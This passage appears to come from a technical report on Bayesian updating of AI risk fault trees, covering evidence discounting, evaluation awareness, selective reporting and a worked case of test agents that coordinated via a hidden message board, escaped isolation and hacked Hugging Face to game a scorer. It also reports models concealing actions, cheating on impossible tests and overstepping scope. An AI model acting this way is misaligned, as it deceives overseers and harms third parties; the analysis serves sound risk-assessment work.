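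Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other answers that would be just as useful to an attacker. A smaller experiment counted harmful answers more broadly. In it, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and was correct in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues also predicted how often different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, although a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

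The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that the test queries come from the same source as queries in actual use. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts. The forecasts could therefore help estimate E5 for a known style of attack, but they would not cover a newly invented style or a change in the model.

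### Discounting old evidence

All these methods yield evidence about the particular system tested. By early 2025, Jones and colleagues had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. By the end of that year, SaferAI was using the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 to represent the state of the art in hacking. Without results from earlier models, an analyst will never have much data, but giving all those results full weight will make the analyst too confident.

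One compromise is to raise the likelihood of the old evidence to a power δ between 0 and 1. If the event happened k times in n trials of the old system,

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + δk, b + δ(n − k)).

With δ = 1 the old trials count in full, with δ = 0 they don't count, and with δ = 0.5 each counts as half a trial. Suppose the technical limits (E2) have the prior Beta(1, 9) and held in all 100 tests with the previous model. The estimate for the new model before any new tests is then:

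| Weight δ | Estimate for E2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.1 |

Discounting limits how much evidence can accumulate. If the weight of all earlier tests is multiplied by δ with each new model, and each model passes n tests, the total weight never exceeds n/(1 − δ). With 100 tests per model and δ = 0.5, the limit is 200 tests, so the estimate for E2 can't fall below about 0.005 however many models pass.

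The right value of δ depends on how similar the new system is to the old one, which results for the old system can't show. Littlewood and Strigini wanted a convincing measure of similarity between software products and found that none existed. Tests of the new system provide evidence about δ only slowly. The probability of passing 20 tests in a row was 0.84 with δ = 1 and 0.75 with δ = 0.5, so an analyst who sees that result still can't tell which weight was better. By the time the new system has failed often enough to show which was better, the analyst hardly needs the old evidence. A developer could check how much failure rates changed between past models, but ten releases provide only nine comparisons, and the next change may be larger than any earlier one.

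The pace of AI progress gives a rough idea of how quickly evidence becomes outdated. Suppose capability doubles every d months and the analyst halves the weight of old evidence with each doubling. After t months, the weight is 2^(−t/d). Year-old evidence keeps half its weight if d is twelve months, but only an eighth if d is four. With a four-month doubling time, a record without catastrophes counts for at most about 1.14 years at full weight, however long it is. The mean probability of the residual cause described earlier, which has a Beta(1, 99) prior, would then never fall below about 0.0099, whereas ten catastrophe-free years at full weight would lower it to 0.0091.

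Halving the weight with each doubling is still a judgement, because capability is not the same as the probability of failure. A more capable model may attempt harm less often but be better at getting past technical limits. Evidence about how quickly staff respond to an alert may stay valid through several models, while evidence about misuse can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers get better tools. Jackson and colleagues observe that existing methods for measuring cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics.

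Discounting can also move an estimate only back towards the prior. If the prior mean for E2 is 0.1 and the new model can get past the limits 30% of the time, no value of δ will raise the estimate to 0.3 after a clean record, so the analyst would have to change the prior.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

As an alternative to choosing δ, Zhao and colleagues propose stating the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one and again assuming the worst about everything else. In their self-driving example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality. A developer who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, the developer needs 19 million more, and at 80%, about 170 million, well over twice the old version's requirement. The new version can need more miles than the old one did because the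 developer has no direct belief that it meets the design target, only that it is probably no worse than its predecessor.

For the misuse safeguards in the example tree, suppose the old version passed the 162 tests it needed at a prior confidence of 0.5. If the developer is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version must still pass 113 tests without a failure, so the 10% doubt about the update removes more than two-thirds of the benefit of the old tests.

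Developers may also treat good and bad results differently after an update. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. Suppose the technical limits fail in 4 of 100 tests, which takes E2 from Beta(1, 9) to Beta(5, 105), with a mean of 0.045. If the developer then repairs the fault, drops the four failures and keeps the 96 successes, the estimate falls to 0.009, although nobody has tested the repaired version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that running the system for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair.

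A model's use can change even if the model does not. The example tree gives a harmful attempt (E1) a probability of 0.2 a year. If the developer runs twice as many copies, and each is as likely as before to make an attempt, independently of the others, the probability rises to 0.36. With ten times as many copies, it is 0.89. Counting each task as a trial would account for the extra volume, but not for new kinds of task.

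When the record is short, one option is to predict only a short period ahead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release self-driving cars in stages, making conservative predictions for a limited period and updating them as the cars accumulate safe operation. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, ten months without a failure give a probability of 10/11, or 91%, that the next month will also be free of failures. If a developer replaced its model every four months and didn't count earlier models' records as evidence, it would have at most three months of evidence at the start of any month, and the probability would be at most 75%.

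## Evidence from the developer's own tests

Most of the evidence about how an AI system behaves comes from evaluations, which the developer usually designs, runs and reports itself. These evaluations may not meet the last of the six conditions, that the chance of recording an event does not depend on what happened, because the developer has a stake in the results. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

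An evaluation also gives only noisy evidence about the events in the tree. In the example tree, E1 is a serious attempt at harm during a year of real use, whereas an evaluation records what the system did in a staged situation. Before updating on the result, the analyst has to know how often a dangerous system would pass the test and how often a harmless one would fail.

### How much a clean result is worth

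Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a new model has a dangerous disposition, such as a readiness to sabotage its developer's work. A test detects the disposition with a probability of 0.9 (its sensitivity) and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(dangerous given a clean result) = 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024.

Evaluation awareness makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a dangerous model has a 0.3 chance of being able to recognise every test of this kind, and that it then always behaves well. Its chance of passing one test rises from 0.1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and a clean result lowers the probability of danger only to 0.085. After n clean tests, a dangerous model's chance of having passed them all is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1^n. This never drops below 0.3, so the probability of danger levels off at 0.06 / 0.86, or about 0.07. Only a different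 kind of test, which the model might not recognise, could lower it further.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. Suppose the developer runs five independent versions of the test and publishes one that the model passed. A dangerous model that cannot recognise tests will pass at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41, so the correct posterior is 0.093. A reader who thinks the published test was the only one will calculate 0.024.

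| Evidence | Model cannot recognise tests | 0.3 chance that a dangerous model recognises them |
|---|---|---|
| One clean test, the only one run | 0.024 | 0.085 |
| One clean test, chosen from five | 0.093 | 0.128 |
| Five clean tests out of five | 0.0000025 | 0.070 |

A developer can choose among versions of a test without acting in bad faith. If it looks for bugs in the test only after an alarming result, it is in effect running the test until the model passes.

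In the example tree, suppose that a dangerous model always makes a serious attempt within the year and a harmless one never does. The probability of E1 is then the probability that the model is dangerous. One clean result lowers the probability of the top event from 0.003 to 0.0012 if models can't recognise tests, and to 0.0018 if there is a 0.3 chance that a dangerous model can recognise them.

Even 0.0018 may be too low, because clean results select for the models that are hardest to catch. Of the dangerous models that pass one test, 81% (0.3 / 0.37) recognise tests, and such models may also be good at evading monitoring. Suppose monitoring and response (E3) fail with a probability of 0.24 against a model that recognises tests and 0.04 against one that does not, which averages to the original 0.1. After one clean test, the probability that they fail against a dangerous model rises to 0.20.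 The first branch of the tree therefore falls only from 0.002 to 0.0017, even though the test cuts the probability of a dangerous disposition by 58%.

### Measurements of evaluation awareness

The 0.3 figure is illustrative, but researchers have measured related quantities. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges.

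Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied whether models notice a test without being asked and act differently as a result. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

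Tests could also overstate the danger, because some AI systems are apparently more willing to attack when they believe they are in an exercise. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incidents in which AI agents acted, or tried to act, outside the scope their operators had set. In one, Google's Gemini broke into three real systems during a hacking evaluation and stopped each time it recognised that the target was real. In another, an Anthropic research model ended its attack after realising that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its exercise.

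The analyst can allow for this with a false-alarm rate. If a harmless model fails the test described above 20% of the time because it responds as if the situation were a game, a failure raises the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.53. With no false alarms, the probability would rise to 1.

None of these measurements shows how often a dangerous model passes the test, which is the rate required for the Bayesian update. Researchers could estimate this rate by deliberately training a model to have a hidden disposition and checking whether the test finds it. But a planted disposition may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and the result would apply only to models of similar ability.

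### When a gap is evidence

The re-entry likelihood is correct only if the unobserved events are missing at random. To see why, include the recording process. Let x stand for the recorded events, y for the unrecorded ones and R for the pattern of which events have a record. The full likelihood is

the sum over all possible y of P(x, y) × P(R given x and y).

De Persis and colleagues use only the first factor. This is correct if the second factor is the same for every y and doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities, because it then comes out of the sum as a constant and cancels in Bayes' rule. If the second factor varies with y, it has to stay in the sum.

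In the earlier record from the four-event tree, nobody observed E2 and the likelihood did not contain p2. If the sensor for E2 fails 80% of the time when E2 happens, because E2 damages it, and 20% of the time otherwise, the likelihood has an extra factor of 0.8p2 + 0.2(1 − p2). With p2 at 0.05, the missing reading raises the probability that E2 happened on that flight from 0.05 to 0.17, whereas the re-entry method would have left it at 0.05.

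Test results lost by accident, such as when a camera pointed the wrong way, should affect the estimate differently from results the developer chose not to publish. Suppose a developer stages 50 attacks on the technical limits (E2 in the example tree), and the limits fail five times and hold 45 times. If the prior for the failure rate is Beta(1, 9), the full record gives Beta(6, 54), with a mean of 0.1. If the developer publishes all 45 results in which the limits held but only one failure, an analyst who treats the other results as missing at random gets Beta(2, 54), with a mean of 0.036. If 80% of all the results had instead been lost at random, one failure and nine results in which the limits held would have remained on average, and the estimate would have stayed near 0.1.

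An analyst who knew that the developer published every success and one failure in five could correct for the missing failures. But outsiders rarely know a developer's rule for publishing, and the developer may not have one.

The AI system itself can also create gaps by concealing what it does. According to Bouke, concealment makes a monitor that can stop an agent less likely to do so, which changes what happens. When the monitor only watches, concealment does not change events but removes some of them from the record, so both attempts and successes look rarer than they are. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that developers should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

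### Should silence count as bad news?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. To apply this to AI, suppose ten developers run the same safety test, and their models fail it at rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. If nobody publishes, outsiders will assume that each model fails at the average rate of 5.5%. The five developers with lower rates would look better if they published, so they do. Outsiders now know that the silent developers average 8%, so those at 6% and 7% have a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst result is silent, since it has nothing to gain from publishing.

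The argument holds only if outsiders know that the developer has a result, the developer can withhold the result but can't lie about it, and publishing costs nothing. Outsiders must also draw the right conclusion from silence, and the developer must expect them to.

Silence is much stronger evidence of danger when outsiders know that the developer ran the test. Suppose that the test has a sensitivity of 0.9, as in the earlier example without evaluation awareness, and that developers publish 80% of clean results and 30% of bad ones. If outsiders know that a developer ran the test, silence raises the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.45. If they think there is a 50% chance that the developer ran it, silence raises the probability to 0.26. A regulator could make silence more informative by requiring developers to register their tests in advance.

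A published clean result still lowers the probability to 0.024, because the developer is as likely to publish a clean result from a dangerous model as one from a harmless model. Selective publication does not weaken a published result if the developer had only one to publish. It misleads readers who ignore the absence of a published result, or who don't know how many results the developer had to choose from.

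Publishing also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, while other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. If developers withheld information only for reasons unrelated to how alarming it was, their silence would not be evidence of how alarming it was.

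Even a developer that applies its secrecy rules in good faith could withhold more bad news than good, because honest reasons for secrecy can depend on the result. If testers find a way around a safeguard, their results include instructions an attacker could use, but if they find nothing, the results are safe to publish. Similarly, details of how AI speeds up a company's research are most valuable to competitors when the speed-up is large, which is also when it is most worrying.

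### Attempts and barriers in published evaluations

A published result may also be too coarse for the tree. Besides the incidents, Bouke audited 102 evaluations of AI agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. In Bouke's model, the probability that an agent oversteps its scope at a given step is

e = a × b,

where a is the probability that it tries and b is the probability that the attempt takes effect if it does. In the example tree, a corresponds roughly to a harmful attempt (E1) and b to a failure of the technical limits (E2).

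An evaluation that counts only successful attempts measures e. To split e into a and b, it would also have to count attempts that the environment blocked. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 12 of those did so only partly.

Two studies in the audit that recorded both attempts and successes show how much information a single rate leaves out. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). On success rates alone, the first model looks more than three times as dangerous, but the second model tried slightly more often and its environment blocked most of its attempts.

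The split matters whenever the real environment differs from the test. Suppose an agent overstepped its scope in 4% of evaluation runs. It might rarely try (a = 0.04) in an environment with no barriers (b = 1), or usually try (a = 0.8) against strong barriers (b = 0.05). If a customer then uses the agent behind barriers that fail half the time, the expected rate is 2% in the first case and 40% in the second.

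A barrier that never fails makes the agent look perfectly behaved. In one study, researchers found no unauthorised tool use in 840 runs, whether the model reasoned a little or a lot. Bouke points out that the environment blocked the prohibited tools, so no violation could have appeared however often the agent tried. The agents did probe the rules more often when they reasoned more.

Small changes to a test can also alter the result. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. When researchers let OpenAI's GPT-5 flag a task for a human instead of cheating, its cheating rate on one group of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. An analyst using either figure in a fault tree has to know whether real users will give the model that option.

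The length of the test matters too. If an agent has a constant probability e of overstepping at each step, and a total probability h of reaching any end state (finishing the task, stopping safely or overstepping), the probability that it oversteps within K steps is

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of overstepping and a 1% chance of finishing. It would overstep in 9% of ten-step tests and 43% of 100-step tests. A second agent, which also has an 8% chance at each step of recognising that it is stuck and stopping safely, would overstep in 6.5% of the ten-step tests and 10% of the 100-step tests. The difference between the two agents is much larger in the longer test.

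An analyst therefore needs to know how often agents stop and how often they run out of steps in order to extrapolate. Bouke found that none of the 102 evaluations published everything the model requires. Fifty-eight did not record safe stopping, and 79 did not distinguish running out of steps from failing. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of running time, so their rates are not directly comparable.

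These counts depend on judgement. Bouke did the first reading alone, and a second reader who checked a sample agreed on only about three-quarters of the yes-or-no questions about blocked attempts, running out of steps and published records. A strict count would reduce the 23 evaluations to 11, so the main finding, that most evaluations can't separate attempts from barriers, doesn't depend on the disputed cases.

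### Incident reports and their delays

The same problem is worse with incident reports, because people usually write them when a barrier has failed. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's action had an effect outside the permitted scope, and the other two were experiments designed to stay inside a sandbox. These incidents are not a representative sample of attempts, so they don't show that barriers fail about nine times in ten. If barriers stopped 90% of attempts and developers reported only the rest, there would be about nine unreported attempts for every report.

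The 22 incidents also come mainly from the developers' and evaluators' own work. Twelve happened during evaluations, six in internal tests, three in environments that reached public services, and only one in ordinary deployment. Agents may rarely overstep in ordinary use, but it could also be that customers watch their agents less closely than testers do, or have less reason to report what they see.

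The reports often come months after the incidents. According to the audit, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and it became public after another 44 days, on 24 September. Bouke gives the month of both the event and the disclosure for 19 of the 22 incidents. The median gap is three months and the longest is eleven. The typical gap is probably longer, because the audit closed on 26 September and could not include incidents that nobody had yet disclosed.

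A recent quiet period is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an analyst expects an incident in half of all months. Nine of the 19 incidents became public within two months, so if no incident from a month that ended two months ago has become public, the probability that one occurred is still about 0.35. The correct likelihood for such a month is 1 − fp instead of 1 − p, where p is the monthly probability of an incident and f is the share of incidents that would have become public by now. If a developer replaces its models every four months, much of the record for one model will appear only after the next model has replaced it.

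### What outside assessors can see

An outsider with access to a company's internal data can check some of this evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

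Earlier arrangements gave outsiders less. In reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", so the developer chooses which findings to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

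An analyst should not count such an evaluation and the developer's own report as independent evidence. Suppose each makes a model appear safe and would alone reduce the odds of danger tenfold. If they are independent, together they lower the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.0025. If the assessor only re-examined the developer's data, the correct probability may still be close to 0.024.

METR's deepest investigation so far examined how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been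 surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Access to internal models changed the evidence on acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models to an index of benchmark scores, one of METR's main measures, raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. A company's unreleased models are often its most capable, so the public record is least complete for the models an analyst most needs to assess.

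In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

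Redactions do not always matter this much. Sato wrote, in reply to a reader's question, that the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions.

The rate of progress affects how quickly old evidence should lose weight, though it is not an event in the example tree. Suppose capability used to double every eight months, and the analyst halves the weight of old evidence with each doubling, as in the previous section. If progress is now twice as fast, year-old evidence keeps 12.5% of its weight. It keeps 26% if progress is 1.3 times as fast and 4% if it is three times as fast. An outsider who could see the redacted evidence might narrow that range, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement.

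METR also reviewed what Anthropic had published on the same question in its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

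"Not yet by a factor of 2" and "1.97" are both accurate, but they would lead an analyst to different conclusions. METR's estimate from the benchmark index had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If an estimate of 1.97 were about as uncertain, there would be a nearly 50% chance that the true factor exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

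Assessors can disagree with a developer's argument without judging whether the developer was right to leave evidence out. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and unclear questions. The report also drew on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

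Outside access is most useful against selective reporting. In the earlier example, an assessor who can see the results of all five versions of the test will know if the model failed any of them. If the model passed all five, the probability of danger is 0.070, compared with 0.128 for a reader who knows only that the developer picked a passing result from the five. Assessors can also find out which tests the developer ran, when it detected an incident and how many attempts its barriers blocked, if somebody recorded them.

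Outside evaluators can also test barriers themselves. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and another worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to do the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These tests give direct evidence about monitoring (E3) from people with no reason to want the barrier to hold, but they don't show how often a real attempt would use the same weaknesses.

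Evaluation awareness remains a problem when an assessor runs the tests, because the model may recognize those as tests too. In the example, the probability is still 0.070 even with complete access to the results, and more tests of the same kind don't change it. An assessor might learn more from records of real use or from the model's internal workings, but a system that conceals its actions could leave gaps in the records.

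Giving outside evaluators access also moves the selection problem from the tests to the published report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about them, then approved which of that information METR could disclose. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which would give some institutions more detail than the public. A regulator with the full evidence could then update the tree on the results, while the public would have to update on the regulator's conclusion and track record.

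## A worked update on the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The intrusion is a good case to try the method on because it completed part of a path in the example tree and is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports their findings for METR from six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

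### The intrusion

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on isolated virtual computers to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

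OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some found that they could leave each other messages in a shared internal service meant for installing software, and they also reached the internet through it. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and copied four private code repositories.

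Their apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Agents had worked out how to produce the secret string without using the flaw, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's report places more emphasis on the search for solutions. The agents were wrong about the scorer, which did not check how they had obtained the string. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve their scores.

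| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | The service fails, staff rebuild it, and evaluations resume |
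| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, then says so publicly |

The sources date the incident differently because they cover different periods. Bouke lists it under May, when the message boards began. The METR investigation stops at 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's account continues to 19 July, when agents gained control of part of the company's research infrastructure. This later activity triggered that day's alert. Hugging Face had found the intrusion into its own systems (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026) before OpenAI knew that its agents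 were responsible.

### Unsolved tasks and the 47-fold ratio

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the total, but they account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke uses these figures to compare how often the two kinds of task came up. If agents discussed D tasks in all, the share of never-solved tasks they discussed is 0.93D/198, and the share of the other 700 is 0.07D/700. The ratio is

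(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

D cancels out, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI did not publish it. Because 93% is rounded, the ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

Unauthorised coordination was about 47 times as common on never-solved tasks as on solved ones. This ratio is based on counts of tasks, so it does not show that an agent with a never-solved task was 47 times as likely to attack anyone. Never-solved tasks are also not the same as impossible ones. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. Some impossible tasks may therefore count as solved because a model obtained the string in another way.

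Reasoning effort mattered as well as task difficulty. Bouke reads from OpenAI's chart that almost no agents joined the message board at the three lowest effort settings, compared with about 7% at the highest. The probability of a harmful attempt (E1) therefore depends on what the developer asks its systems to do and how long it lets them try. If agents had discussed the never-solved tasks only as often as the others, the board would have had 91% fewer tasks. But the yearly probability of an attempt might fall by much less, because a single agent that starts a message board can draw in hundreds of others.

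### Which events in the tree happened?

The technical limits clearly failed (E2). Deciding whether there was a seriously harmful attempt (E1) takes more judgement. The attack was outside the agents' authorised scope, and many of them acknowledged this in their reasoning. But E1 also requires an action that could reach a threshold in California's SB 53, such as $1 billion of damage, if nobody stopped it.

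Administrator-level access to a widely used platform could plausibly lead to damage on that scale, although the agents were not trying to cause it. If the analyst decides that the attack does not count as a serious attempt, and nothing else that year does, the estimate for the tree's first branch falls from 0.002 to 0.0018. The calculations below assume that the attack does count.

Since there was no catastrophe, the AND gate implies that E3 did not happen, so monitoring and response must have worked. This is hard to accept given what OpenAI's staff and tools did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that the alert of 27 June had led responders to the message board two weeks before the break-in. When staff rebuilt the shared service in July, they blocked one route that the agents had used, but agents were back on the internet within about a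 day of the evaluations resuming. OpenAI did not stop the evaluation during the attack on Hugging Face, and its next alert came six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off.

Two other things limited the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the rest.

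There are three ways to record this in the tree:

- **Containment worked.** This is reasonable if "monitoring and response" includes the company under attack.
- **Containment was never tested.** The agents wanted information about a scorer, and at least one held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Nobody knows whether monitoring and response would have stopped agents that wanted to do as much damage as possible.
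- **Containment failed.** If E3 refers only to the developer's own monitoring and response, all three events happened without a catastrophe. The tree does not allow this combination, so its likelihood is zero and the tree must be missing a barrier.

The evidence is more likely if OpenAI's own safeguards failed than if they worked. The METR investigation could not settle whether they failed, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

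### One trial or 700?

Suppose the analyst began 2026 with the priors Beta(2, 8) for E1, Beta(1, 9) for E2 and Beta(1, 9) for E3. Their means are the original 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the whole year counts as one trial, the intrusion adds one occurrence of E1, one of E2 and, if containment worked, one non-occurrence of E3. The posteriors are Beta(3, 8), Beta(2, 9) and Beta(1, 10), and the branch has a probability of

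3/11 × 2/11 × 1/11 ≈ 0.0045.

This is more than twice the original 0.002. With the misuse branch included, the probability of a catastrophe rises from 0.003 to 0.0055, which would put the developer over a regulatory limit of 0.005. If containment was never tested, E3 stays at 0.1 and the branch comes to 0.0050. The two readings give similar results here because one success hardly changes the estimate for E3.

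If the developer's containment failed, the tree needs a fourth event, that outsiders also fail to stop the attack. With a Beta(1, 1) prior for this event, the branch starts at 0.001. After the intrusion, E3 has a mean of 2/11 and the new event has a mean of 1/3, so the branch triples to

3/11 × 2/11 × 2/11 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0030.

An analyst might instead count each of the 700 attacking agents as an independent trial. If containment worked every time, the posteriors are Beta(702, 8), Beta(701, 9) and Beta(1, 709), and the branch has a probability of

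702/710 × 701/710 × 1/710 ≈ 0.0014.

This calculation would give a lower risk estimate for a larger attack than for a small one. The estimate falls because the calculation counts 700 successes for monitoring and response, which outweigh the 700 failures of the technical limits. If containment was never tested, E3 stays at 0.1 and the same count gives 0.098, about 70 times the estimate with those successes included.

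The 700 agents cannot be counted as independent trials, because they shared a message board, copied each other's methods and ran mostly on the same model. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack, and one lock-out by Hugging Face ended the attack for all the agents still running. The 700 also include only agents that attacked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, so a posterior of 0.99 for E1 does not measure how often an agent attempts harm.

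The unit has also changed, from probability per year for the original 0.002 to probability per agent for 0.0014. If another 700 agents attacked under the same assumptions, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one catastrophe.

The effective number of trials lies somewhere between one and 700. If it is n, and containment worked each time, the branch has a probability of

(n + 2)(n + 1) / (n + 10)³.

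The estimate for the branch rises to about 0.017 when n is around 15 and then declines, but it stays above the original 0.002 until n reaches about 470. By the formula for effective sample size, 700 agents count as about 470 independent trials only if the correlation between them is below 0.001. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about ten trials, and the estimate is 0.016. The intrusion should therefore raise the estimate for any realistic correlation.

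### If the failures share a cause

The calculations so far assume that E1, E2 and E3 are independent. They could instead all depend on the hidden condition C, that the model is much better at hacking and concealment than the developer realises. C has a prior probability of 0.05.

If containment worked, the likelihood of what happened is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192 if C holds and 0.168 × 0.0737 × 0.926 = 0.0115 if it does not. The probability of C rises to

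0.05 × 0.192 / (0.05 × 0.192 + 0.95 × 0.0115) ≈ 0.468.

All three events happen together with a probability of 0.288 if C holds and 0.0009 otherwise. If C persists into the next year, the branch therefore has a probability of

0.468 × 0.288 + 0.532 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.135,

up from 0.0153 before the intrusion. If containment was never tested, the factors for E3 drop out of the likelihoods, leaving 0.48 and 0.0124. The probability of C is then 0.67, and the branch comes to 0.193.

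| Assumptions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
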